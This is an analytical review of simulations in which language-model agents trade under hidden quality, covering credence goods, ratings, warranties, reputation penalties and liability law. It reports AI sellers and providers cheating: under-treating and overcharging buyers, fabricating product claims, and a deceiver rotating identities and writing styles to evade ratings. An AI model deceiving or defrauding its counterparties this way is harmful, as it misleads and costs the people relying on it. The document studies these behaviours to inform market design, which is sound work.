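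Existing law partly supports holding the first provider responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says courts will likely treat an AI system as the instrument of the firm that deploys it, so A's operator would probably answer for A's choice of B. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an agent to an independent contractor. In its example of an agent that commits its user to an expensive sponsorship, the user's liability depends on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the agent's methods. The developer or deployer may be liable for leaving out safeguards such as spending caps. The main evidence would be a complete log of the agent's actions, but in a commercial chain each firm may hold only its own part of the log.

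The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software and AI systems. It makes producers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Courts presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Product liability mainly protects individuals against injury and property damage, so a firm that loses money because of a wrong contract summary would usually have to rely on its agreement with the first provider.

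## Simulated markets in which AI buyers choose by price

The theory of hidden quality has to assume either that buyers work out what quality to expect or that they take the cheapest offer. Language models might do either, which can be tested by letting them trade with each other. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a market for a credence good. They used the game from an experiment with 936 students that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011, so the model's results can be compared with people's.

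### The rules of the game

Each market has four providers and four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but the buyer doesn't know which. The provider it chooses diagnoses the problem at no cost and without error, then picks one of two treatments. The expensive treatment costs the provider 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing, but the buyer pays in both cases. A buyer can also stay out of the market and receive 1.60.

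Each provider posts two whole-number prices from 1 to 11, one for each treatment, and every buyer sees all the prices before choosing. In the contract example, the expensive treatment would be a large model, and the cheap one would be a small model that can handle only simple contracts. The planner can't tell whether its contract is simple.

A provider can cheat in three ways:

- Under-treatment is giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem.
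- Over-treatment is giving the expensive treatment to a buyer with a small problem.
- Overcharging is giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Erlei and Meub ran the game without rules against cheating and with two kinds of protection, verifiability and liability. Under verifiability, buyers see which treatment they got and providers must charge the matching price, so providers cannot overcharge. Under liability, providers must solve the buyer's problem, so they cannot under-treat.

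Buyers learn what they earned, so they notice when a problem wasn't solved. This makes the game easier than buying contract summaries, whose faults they may never discover.

### What self-interested traders should do

Suppose everyone cares only about their own income and knows that the others do too. With no rules, a provider earns most by giving every buyer the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. The cheap treatment solves only small problems, which half the buyers have, so buyers gain an average of 5 minus the price. They do better than the 1.60 they would get by staying out only if the price is 3 or less. The provider would earn nothing at a price of 2, so 3 is the only price that suits both sides. All buyers should therefore buy, and half the problems should stay unsolved.

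Under liability, providers spend an average of 4 per job because half the problems need the expensive treatment. They still charge everyone the higher price, which competition should bring down to 5.

When treatment is verifiable, buyers can predict what a provider will do by subtracting its costs from its prices. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the provider 2 and the expensive one costs 6. Prices of 4 and 7 give a profit margin of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so the provider will always choose the cheap one. Prices of 3 and 8 give margins of 1 and 2, so it will always choose the expensive one. With prices of 3 and 7, both margins are 1, so the provider gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, and the theory assumes that it chooses the right one.

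Buyers who understand this prefer equal margins. At prices of 3 and 7, they pay 5 on average and always get a solution, which leaves them with an average gain of 5. A provider with unequal margins can offer them a gain of at most 3, so it should lose its customers. Equal margins signal honesty because they remove the reason to cheat, though an indifferent provider could still cheat.

| Rules | What providers should do | Price of cheap and expensive treatment | Buyer's average income | Income of the whole market |
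|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always treat cheaply and charge the higher price | Any, 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | Treat and charge correctly | 3, 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Liability | Treat correctly and charge the higher price | Any, 5 | 5 | 24 |

### Markets with a single round

Erlei and Meub first simulated 600 one-round markets, 50 for each combination of rules and provider instructions. Some providers received no goal, which shows the model's default behaviour. Others were told to maximise their own income, to care only about fairness towards the buyer, or to maximise their and the buyer's combined income. The table shows the average prices of the two treatments and how many buyers bought.

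| Providers' instructions | No rules | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal (default) | 5 and 8, no buyers | 4 and 7, all buyers | 8 and 8, all buyers |
| Own income | 5 and 7, no buyers | 5 and 9, no buyers | 8 and 8, all buyers |
| Fairness | 4 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, no buyers | 6 and 8, all buyers |
| Joint income | 2 and 6, nearly all buyers | 2 and 3, all buyers | 2 and 6, all buyers |

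Without rules, most of these markets broke down because prices were too high. A buyer that expected the cheap treatment at a price of 7 or 8 would lose 2 or 3 on average, so it was right to stay out. Default and self-interested providers did intend to cheat every customer, but none of the four groups charged as little as the predicted price of 3.

In the markets with verifiable treatment, all the buyers accepted default providers' prices of 4 and 7, which reward a provider for always using the cheap treatment. Buying at those prices is worth 5 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the buyers would have got by staying out. None of them accepted self-interested providers' prices of 5 and 9, which have equal margins, although buying at those prices from an honest provider would be worth 3. The buyers seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored the margins.

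Distrust alone can't explain this pattern, because a distrustful buyer would have refused 4 and 7 as well. Still, the buyers were probably lucky to refuse 5 and 9, because self-interested providers intended widespread fraud in these markets too, even though they had little or nothing to gain from it at those prices.

Liability brought every buyer into the market, as expected, but it did not bring prices down to 5. At a price of 8, the buyer keeps 2 of the 6 that an average job creates and the provider keeps 4. Erlei and Meub did not run longer markets with liability, so it is unclear whether competition would have lowered the price over time.

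### Sixteen rounds with the same players

In the longer simulations, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds and could see their own past prices, choices and income. There were 15 markets for each combination of rules, instructions and reputation. In markets with reputation, each provider kept the same label throughout, so buyers could remember how it had served them. In the other markets, the labels changed between rounds.

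Repeating the market got most buyers to buy. With self-interested providers and no rules, almost nobody bought at the opening prices, but the providers soon cut them, and most buyers were in the market from the fourth round on. The higher price settled between about 4 and 6. Providers kept giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price, so a purchase earned the buyer at most about 1 on average. Buyers who expected to be cheated should have stayed out at any price above 3.40.

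The buyers put pressure only on prices. With verifiable treatment, default and self-interested providers ended up charging about 3 for the cheap treatment and less than 6 for the expensive one. The expensive treatment costs 6 to provide, so a provider would have lost money by treating a big problem properly. At least 97% of the customers with big problems got the cheap treatment. If half the problems are small, a purchase at a price just under 3 is worth a little over 2 on average, which is more than the 1.60 from staying out. But buyers facing default providers without reputation earned only 1.33 a round.

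This also explains why verifiable treatment did not help the market as a whole. If providers use the cheap treatment for every problem, an average job creates 5 − 2 = 3, whether or not buyers can see the treatment. Verification can raise that figure only if buyers reward providers whose margins are equal.

### What reputation did to buyers' income

Reputation had opposite effects on buyers depending on the providers' instructions. In markets with no rules and self-interested providers, the four buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds with reputation and 160 without it. With default providers, they earned 184 with reputation and 103 without it. They would have earned about 102 by staying out of the market.

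These large differences are probably due in large part to which problems the buyers happened to have. Self-interested providers solved only small problems, so the share of small problems can be calculated from buyers' income. The averages in Erlei and Meub's comparison table imply that small problems made up about 69% of purchases without reputation and 48% with it. For default providers, the shares were about 63% and 73%. Independent draws with equal chances would almost never produce shares so far from half, so the way the simulation assigned problems probably differed between the conditions.

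The next table shows estimates of what buyers would have earned if exactly half their problems had been small and prices, fraud and the number of purchases had stayed as observed.

| Providers' instructions | Reputation | Buyers' reported income | Estimate with half the problems small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | No | 160 | 79 |
| Own income | Yes | 55 | 67 |
| No goal (default) | No | 103 | 41 |
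| No goal (default) | Yes | 184 | 71 |

Each effect has the same direction but is much smaller, and in all four cases buyers would have done better by staying out of the market. The default model cheated a little less when buyers could recognise it, under-treating about 87% of the customers with big problems, compared with nearly all of them when buyers couldn't. Self-interested providers under-treated everyone either way.

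In theory, reputation may not help in a game with a known end. A provider has no reason to be honest in the last round, so buyers expect it to cheat then, however it behaved in the round before. It therefore has no reason to be honest in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round before it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that the game also has better outcomes, in which some providers charge 5 in the first nine rounds and usually treat buyers properly. Buyers can reward such a provider by coming back, which costs them nothing if its rivals charge the same.

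A simpler obstacle is that all four providers were copies of one model with the same instructions, so a buyer that left a dishonest provider could only switch to another like it. Reputation could therefore work only by deterring fraud, not by helping buyers find a better provider. Reputation was also private, so buyers could not learn from each other's bad experiences. A marketplace with public ratings and different kinds of provider might give quite different results.

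### Telling providers to be fair

Instructions changed providers' honesty far more than reputation or verification did. Without rules, providers told to be fair under-treated only 2% to 5% of customers with big problems, and those told to maximise joint income under-treated 3% to 6%.

Fairness also reduced the total gains, because those providers gave the expensive treatment to about a quarter of the customers with small problems. If the cheap treatment is priced at 4 and the expensive one at 8, a buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and the provider gains 2. With the expensive treatment they gain 2 each, which is more equal but lowers their combined gain by 4.

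Buyers received nearly all the benefit of honest treatment. The table shows average income per round in the markets without reputation. The uneven mix of problems also affects these figures, mainly in the rows where providers cheated.

| Providers' instructions | Buyer, no rules | Provider, no rules | Buyer, verifiable treatment | Provider, verifiable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal (default) | 1.61 | 2.04 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
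| Own income | 2.50 | 1.31 | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 5.55 | −0.01 | 4.04 | 0.85 |
| Joint income | 6.23 | −0.82 | 5.56 | 0.31 |

With no rules, an operator that could choose its agent's instructions would earn most by leaving the default in place, and providers that maximised joint income ran at a loss. With verifiable treatment, the fair providers earned the most. Erlei and Meub see this as a reason to make treatment verifiable, since it could give operators an incentive to consider their customers. But all the providers in a market had the same instructions, so the simulations did not test whether a single self-interested provider among three fair ones could earn more than any of them by posting the same prices and cheating.

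It might help if buyers could see the providers' instructions. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) predicts that buyers could then count on a provider told to maximize joint income to solve their problem, because under-treating a customer always lowers joint income. The provider would still overcharge, since overcharging only moves money from buyer to provider. The market would work as if there were liability, with a price of 5 and a total income of 24. Fair providers would charge 6 and 8 and share the gains equally, leaving buyers 3 on average, so they would lose their customers to providers that left buyers 5. These predictions depend on buyers being able to trust the published instructions, which are another claim about quality that somebody would have to check.

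### How people played the same game

People in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's experiment also played for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four providers. The table compares them with default GPT-5.1 agents in markets where providers competed and had no reputation.

| | People, no rules | GPT-5.1, no rules | People, verifiable treatment | GPT-5.1, verifiable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who bought | 73% | 77% | 88% | 99% |
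| Customers per provider that had any | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 5.19 | 2.70 |
| Under-treatment of big problems | 73% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buyer's income per round | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.18 | 1.33 |

Human providers also cheated a great deal, and with no rules their buyers would have been better off staying out of the market. But human providers varied much more than GPT-5.1 providers. When each buyer faced a single provider and there were no rules, about 27% of human providers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while a similar share always gave the cheap one. GPT-5.1 providers with the same instructions nearly all behaved the same way. A buyer in a human market can look for an honest provider, and under-treatment fell from 53% to 36% when human markets had both verifiable treatment and reputation.

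The AI buyers also behaved more alike. In an average round without rules, about three of the four bought something, nearly always from the same provider, while human buyers spread their purchases across providers. Using different models may not change this much. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that three commercial models from separate developers all picked the same favourite carrier on the first day of a simulated freight market.

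People ignore margins too. In human markets with verifiable treatment but no competition, about 95% of price offers had a higher margin on the cheap treatment, and about 4% had equal margins. Even when providers posted equal margins, they over-treated 40% of customers with small problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this is because many people care about how their income compares with the customer's. When margins are equal, a provider that earns less than its customer can hurt the customer at no cost to itself.

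Human buyers paid some attention to what the rules implied. With competition and no rules, only the higher price matters, and 68% of purchases went to a provider whose higher price was the lowest. When treatment was verifiable and both prices mattered, this share fell to 52%. Under liability it was 90%, and the market worked almost as predicted, with 99% of buyers making a purchase at an average price of 5.42.

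Erlei and Meub also compare efficiency, and their default agents score 47% without rules, compared with 13% for people. Those scores are misleading, because total income per round was almost the same, at 14.6 and 14.3. The score counts only income above what everyone would have earned without trade, and that baseline was higher for people because human providers could earn 1.60 by not trading. This difference also makes providers' incomes hard to compare.

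### Would another model do the same?

The longer simulations used one model, and nobody appears to have repeated the game with OpenAI's newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The closest thing to a second test is an older one-round version that Erlei ran with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 40 markets per condition. No AI buyer bought anything unless there was liability, and providers again intended to cheat unless their instructions told them to consider the buyer. The results differed when providers were told to maximise joint income. Claude still set prices too high to attract anyone, whereas GPT-5.1 set them so low that it lost money. Erlei also tried GPT-4o and several Llama models, but they had trouble following the rules.

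Models differ widely in how much weight they put on price. *PriceBench* (2026) had 23 models choose between hotel rooms with visible prices and review scores. Over the same 3,600 choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini spent $393. GPT-5.4's strong preference for low prices fits what Erlei and Meub saw in its predecessor. However, these choices don't show how GPT-5.4 reacts when it can't see quality and has to infer it from a provider's incentives.

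*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested another kind of trade with hidden information, in which five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, haggled while one side knew more than the other. Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, and for every model the less informed side captured the larger share of the gains, which is hard to reconcile with simple exploitation of that side. Buyers that can haggle have more options than those in the credence goods game, which could only accept a posted price or leave.

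Erlei and Meub also told the models to pretend to be participants in an experiment and to find a strategy for playing the game. This invites a model to treat cheating as a legitimate move, as it is in many games. A deployed agent that summarises contracts for a paying client may behave more honestly. The simulations are better evidence about buyers than about sellers, because choosing among posted prices is close to what real purchasing agents do.

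### How sellers respond to buyers that compare prices

Even when quality is known, a buyer that compares prices well isn't always better off. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated two sellers of a subscription with complicated fees. An AI buyer with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a buyer that had no calculator but was given the correct total for each offer.

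Ning then calculated which prices and fee formats the sellers would choose once they knew how each buyer responded. In the worst stable outcome for the buyer, its gain was 33 with the calculator and 53 with the totals. A seller can earn more from a few mistakes at high prices than from many at low ones, so the less accurate buyer could get better offers. This ranking is uncertain, because when Ning recalculated the outcomes for resampled sets of contracts, the difference ranged from 13 in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of the totals.

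Comparing more offers can also harm the market. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had language models run five firms that sold an identical product for 365 simulated days. The buyers were simple programs that looked at a few firms chosen at random and bought from the cheapest. Each firm paid 1 per unit, 2 a day in overheads and a 5% daily tax on its cash. Firms started with 500 and went bankrupt when their cash fell below zero, so a firm that sold nothing would have lasted about 50 days.

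When buyers compared three prices, the results depended heavily on the model running the firms. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87% of them went bankrupt. The survivors then raised the price to 3.4 times the unit cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% of firms went bankrupt and the price ended at 3.7 times the unit cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firms went bankrupt and the price settled at 1.9 times the unit cost. Each figure comes from only three runs with five firms each, so 67% is 10 of 15 firms.

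Karten and colleagues tried to prevent these price wars by telling some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors down. How well this worked depended on how many prices buyers could see:

- If each buyer saw one price, three such firms were enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less for all three models.
- If buyers saw three prices, Gemini needed all five firms to follow the instruction before bankruptcies fell to 7%. With three such firms, over 80% of GPT 5.4's firms failed, which is more than with none and may simply reflect the small number of runs.
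- If buyers saw all five prices, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

The last result probably doesn't require anyone to sell below cost. If every buyer sees every price, a firm that charges slightly more than the cheapest one sells nothing, and its overheads and taxes put it out of business in a couple of months. Buyers that compare more prices get a better deal on each purchase but may later face a single seller.

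Quality did not vary in this simulation, so the firms could not save money by delivering something worse, as a provider of contract summaries could. The simulation is therefore evidence only about price competition. It is relevant to hidden quality because, in Klein and Leffler's account, a provider has something to lose by cheating only if it earns a profit margin. Some models could not preserve that margin even when instructed to. Karten and colleagues let sellers misrepresent quality only in a separate used-car market, where buyers could consult ratings.

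## Simulated markets with ratings and warranties

In Erlei and Meub's markets, each buyer knew only its own history with providers. Public ratings let buyers learn from each other, and a staked warranty makes a seller pay for a false claim. Other simulations have tested both, mostly with language models selling ordinary products.

### A market in which lying pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, plays ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. The platform fixes the prices, so sellers can't undercut each other. Sellers decide how many products to make, whether to make them well or badly, and which quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's positive and negative ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

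A high-quality product costs 4 to make and is worth 12 to the buyer, while a low-quality one costs 2 and is worth 4. The price is 8 for anything a seller advertises as high quality and 3 for anything else.

| Quality made | Quality advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | 4 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | High | 6 | −4 |
| High | Low | −1 | 9 |

A seller can spend 18 per round on production, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Nine false listings would earn it 54, while four honest high-quality products would earn 16.

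Bad ratings did not offset this advantage, because buyers had plenty of money and bought every product on sale. A seller with terrible ratings sold as much as one with perfect ratings, so the most profitable strategy was to lie about every product in every round.

More careful buyers would expect such lies and refuse anything advertised as high quality. Sellers would then make low-quality products and describe them honestly, which is the outcome Akerlof described. Each trade would create a gain of 2 instead of 8.

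### When a warranty makes honesty pay

In a second version of the market, a seller can stake 8 on a claim of high quality. After the product arrives, the buyer can challenge the claim for a fee of 1. If the claim was false, the buyer receives the seller's 8. The seller then ends up with 6 − 8 = −2, and the buyer with −4 + 8 − 1 = 3.

Suppose buyers challenge false claims with probability p. A false listing with a warranty then earns 6 − 8p on average, and an honest high-quality one earns 4, so lying earns less than honesty when p is above one quarter. An unsure buyer should challenge if it thought the chance of a lie was above one eighth, because at that chance the expected payout, 8 × 1/8, equals the fee. Buyers in this market know the true quality by the time they can challenge, so challenging a false claim always gains them 7.

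The one-quarter threshold applies to a single product, but low-quality products are cheaper to make, so a seller can make more of them. Nine false listings with warranties earn 54 − 72p, where p is the share of false claims that buyers challenge. The best honest use of the same budget, four high-quality products and one low-quality one, earns 17. On this comparison, buyers have to challenge just over half of false claims before honest selling earns more.

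Warranties are voluntary, so a dishonest seller can leave them off. In theory, they work if buyers refuse to buy from sellers who claim high quality without offering one. This would produce a separating equilibrium in which honest sellers attach warranties, which cost them nothing because they get the stake back, and liars either lose the stake or sell nothing. But the simulated buyers bought everything, so a seller interested only in profit could have kept lying without a warranty.

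### What the sellers did

Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. The table shows the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| Honest high-quality products | 216 | 365 |
| Honest low-quality products | 95 | 83 |
| False listings | 45.8 | 14.0 |

False listings fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Even 13% is far below the 100% that the incentives favoured. One likely reason is that the sellers were told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, which turned out to be untrue.

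Most of the improvement came from sellers making more honest high-quality products, rather than from less lying. Buyers gained 709 more with warranties. The 149 extra honest high-quality products account for 594 of that, and the 32 fewer false listings account for only about 127. These products earned sellers 4 each in both versions, so the warranty rules must have changed how sellers planned. Their written reasoning fits this explanation. With ratings alone, they wrote mostly about repairing their reputation, and with warranties they wrote mostly about which quality to make.

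The reported incomes also suggest that no seller lost a stake. Sellers made 84 from their 14 false listings, or exactly 6 each, which is the full profit from an unpunished lie. Either those listings had no warranty, buyers didn't challenge them, or the reported totals leave out the penalties. In the first two cases, the rule changed sellers' choices without anyone enforcing it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that AI buyers would enforce a warranty.

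The size of the effect is uncertain too. The standard deviation of false listings across the five runs with ratings alone was 21.5, and Lei and colleagues treat their results as showing only the direction of the effect. Elsewhere in the paper they report a different number for the ratings-only market, 131.6 false listings per run, without explaining the discrepancy.

### What the sellers said they would do

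In the ratings-only market, the researchers interviewed every seller in every round and kept the answers out of the seller's memory. The sellers always said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. In 63% of interviews they said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, and in 43% they said they would sell low quality at the start, before buyers knew them. Only 16% of answers were in favour of cheating during the delay before new ratings appeared.

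These answers probably overstate the sellers' dishonesty. Each question described a hypothetical situation and offered two choices. The last-round question asked about selling low quality, which a seller can do honestly, and the question about identities told the seller that it already had many bad reviews for fraud. In actual trading, where no one suggested a reason to change identity, sellers took a new one about 11 times per 100 decisions, much less often than the interviews implied.

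### Sellers under pressure

Lei and colleagues also posted alarming news in a channel where sellers could talk to each other. The table shows the average number of false listings per run.

| News | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment the seller can't meet | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warranties nearly eliminated lying in two of the three cases but made little difference in the third, where sellers received news of a price war. The researchers suggest that a price war narrows the advantage of honest work. But the platform's prices never changed, so the sellers were reacting to the news and not to lower margins. With only five runs, the weaker effect could also be due to chance.

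With ratings alone, there were fewer than 10 false listings in all these runs, compared with 45.8 in the main experiment. That is a bigger drop than warranties produced, from 45.8 to 14.0. The chat between sellers may have caused it, although the paper is inconsistent about whether sellers could also talk in the main experiment. GPT-4o's honesty seems to have depended heavily on what else it was reading, so the drop with warranties is a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere.

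### One deceiver with several identities

Agent Bazaar uses a simulated used-car market to test how a dishonest seller can exploit new identities. Karten and colleagues ran each setup three times, with twelve sellers offering cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the seller identities. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it described them as better and used five writing styles to make its listings look unrelated.

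In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and could buy one car. After buying, it learned the car's true condition and could vote on the accuracy of the description. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. New identities started at 0.8, so newcomers began with trust that they would have to earn under Friedman and Resnick's theory. When the rating of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that identity with a new one.

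With three false identities, the deceiver earned less than 5% of revenue. With nine, it earned between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 bought more of its cars than those running on Gemini 3 Flash. These shares are small for a seller with three quarters of the identities, so the buyers were avoiding most of its cars. But they also bought less overall, and the number of bids fell from about 10 per round to 6. Part of that fall may be because only three honest sellers were left.

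Buyers could have done better by paying more attention to ratings. Honest sellers' ratings stayed close to 1, while those of the deceiver's false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused every seller rated below 0.7 would have avoided most of the older false identities, but not the new ones. Karten and colleagues found that buyers did not use this difference systematically. They also ran markets with hidden ratings but give detailed results only for markets with visible ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped.

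Buyers did better when the researchers gave them cautious instructions, which told them to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed condition and to consider the seller's rating and their own past purchases. When the deceiver had six false identities and the buyers were Gemini models, these instructions cut the deceiver's share by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from large losses to roughly breaking even.

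Training added less. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward for spotting false sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The trained model's purchase rate was still 11% for false sellers and only 17% to 33% for honest ones. The limit of one car per round may partly explain the low rate for honest sellers.

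### Penalties when the platform cannot see the truth

Buyers in both of these markets find out what they bought. Real platforms often must rely on complaints, which miss some fraud and include some mistakes. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, looked for a penalty that works under these conditions.

The sellers are language models that write listings for real products from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each seller sees its rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, and can add further claims. The researchers count an added claim as fabricated if the product's full record doesn't support it. The platform never sees this record.

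Under competitive pressure, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, despite an instruction to be honest. However, one prompt made beating competitors the seller's only objective, and another instructed it to ignore generic disclaimers. These rates show how the models behave when an honesty instruction conflicts with another instruction, and are weak evidence of how often such models lie by default.

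Fabrication also persuaded buyers. When language models chose between an honest listing and one that invented features for the same product, with no way to check those features, they picked the second in 80% to nearly 100% of cases.

The proposed penalty depends on a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, and its complaint rate D. The platform forgives complaints up to a rate τ. Above that, it reduces the seller's reputation by

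c(1 + λr)(D − τ),

where c sets the overall strength and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. In the simulation τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller with no reputation would face a penalty of 0.10c and one with a perfect reputation would lose 0.46c. The difference makes up for an assumption that misled buyers complain less about sellers they trust. The platform can't measure this effect from complaints, so it has to guess how large it is.

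Forgiving some complaints protects honest sellers, who receive only mistaken ones. They kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% to 96% under five alternatives, including the Beta reputation system, a standard method that averages a seller's whole history. To choose τ, the platform treats the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints as the normal rate of mistakes. This works best when nearly honest sellers are the largest group, which they may not be in a market where most added claims may be false.

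The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of badly rated sellers. On its own, it barely changed how much the models fabricated. The models changed their behavior only when the researchers added a short note after each fall in reputation, telling the seller that its last change to the listing was hurting it and should be reversed. A version that stayed in the seller's memory cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of the same length, given at the same moments, had almost no effect.

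Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty because sellers that faced no penalty kept fabricating, but their interpretation is only partly convincing. The note tells the seller what to do, although it never mentions honesty, and the lasting version warns that the seller will lose sales if it brings the claim back. A platform also can't insert notes into agents that other firms operate. Those firms would have to add them, which they might do if the penalty made lying unprofitable. Explaining the rule to sellers in every round left fabrication near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

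Sellers could also try to exploit the fact that some complaints are forgiven. The researchers told some seller models to fabricate just enough to stay below the limit, but the models overshot and lost their reputations. A seller that exploited the limit perfectly could cause harm of about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means every buyer was misled, or 0.09 if only 30% of misled buyers complain.

The penalty fails when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. If the limit on complaints is 7.5%, a seller could deceive every customer without a penalty as long as no more than 7.5% of them complained. A market for contract summaries could easily have this problem, since buyers may never discover the mistakes.

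### Reputation in a simulated labour market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates the opposite situation, in which the platform measures the quality of every job. Eight language models and two simple programs competed for up to 16 jobs per round, over 100 rounds and ten runs. In each round, an agent could either bid for work or train in one of four types of task.

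Nobody, including the agent itself, could see an agent's skill. The platform kept a public reputation for each agent on each type of task, which it updated from the agent's job scores and from a test after training. Agents could not change identity or deliberately do worse work, so the simulation covers adverse selection but not moral hazard.

A formula ranked the bids in place of buyers. Each bid's score was r^0.6 × x^−0.4 plus a small random element, where r is the agent's reputation and x is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent that bid 80% of the budget needed a reputation about 28% higher to match one that bid 55%.

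Bidding low was effective. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, earned the largest share of income, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, although its average reputation of 2.80 out of 5 was among the lowest. One of the simple programs always asked for 80% of the budget and went for the best-paid jobs. It earned only 5.2%, although its average reputation of 3.33 was almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's. Price does not fully explain this difference in income, because GPT-OSS-120B also had a better reputation in its strongest type of task, at 4.6 against 3.9.

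Chiu and colleagues then changed the market's rules:

- When the formula's weight on price rose from 0.1 to 0.9, agents with a special planning prompt lowered their bids from 93% of the budget to 62%.
- When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, winning bids in the last ten rounds fell from 71% of the budget to 61%.
- When pay depended on the quality of the work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. Agents trained only a little more on average, so clients may have gained partly by paying less for poor work.

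Reputation also concentrated work among a few agents, because an agent with a good record can take many jobs at once. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and close to 1 when one agent earns everything. In tests with agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation. A marketplace that rates each skill separately would give newcomers more chances than one with a single overall score.

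Chiu and colleagues expect that free and perfect verification would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price alone, but they did not test this. Such verification would probably speed up the fall in prices, but buyers would no longer risk unknowingly paying for bad work.

### Why the results on reputation differ

The table compares these markets with Erlei and Meub's, where reputation had opposite effects on buyers under different instructions.

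| Study | Who sees a seller's record | Can a seller start afresh? | Who learns the true quality | Does a bad record cost sales? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and Meub | Only buyers that dealt with it | No | Each buyer, from its own result | Only if buyers leave |
| Lei and colleagues | Everyone | Yes | Each buyer, after paying | No |
| Karten and colleagues | Everyone | Yes, for the deceiver | Each buyer, after paying | Only if buyers use ratings |
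| Yang and colleagues | The platform, which uses it to set demand | No | Nobody reliably | Yes, automatically |
| Chiu and colleagues | Everyone | No | The platform, for every job | Yes, automatically |

Public ratings do not seem to be enough, since they changed no sales in TruthMarketTwin. Permanent identities aren't enough either. Erlei and Meub's providers had them and mostly cheated anyway, which left buyers with no honest provider to switch to.

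The last column fits the results best. Reputation steered work away from bad sellers in the two simulations whose rules applied it automatically. Where AI buyers had to act on the ratings themselves, they did so inconsistently in Agent Bazaar and not at all in TruthMarketTwin. On this evidence, a marketplace would do better to build ratings into its own ranking than to display them and expect buying agents to use them.

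This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in their models, products and number of rounds. Erlei and Meub did compare lasting labels with changing ones, but the uneven mix of problems made the result unclear. Karten and colleagues ran otherwise identical markets with visible and hidden ratings, but they don't report the hidden-rating results in detail.

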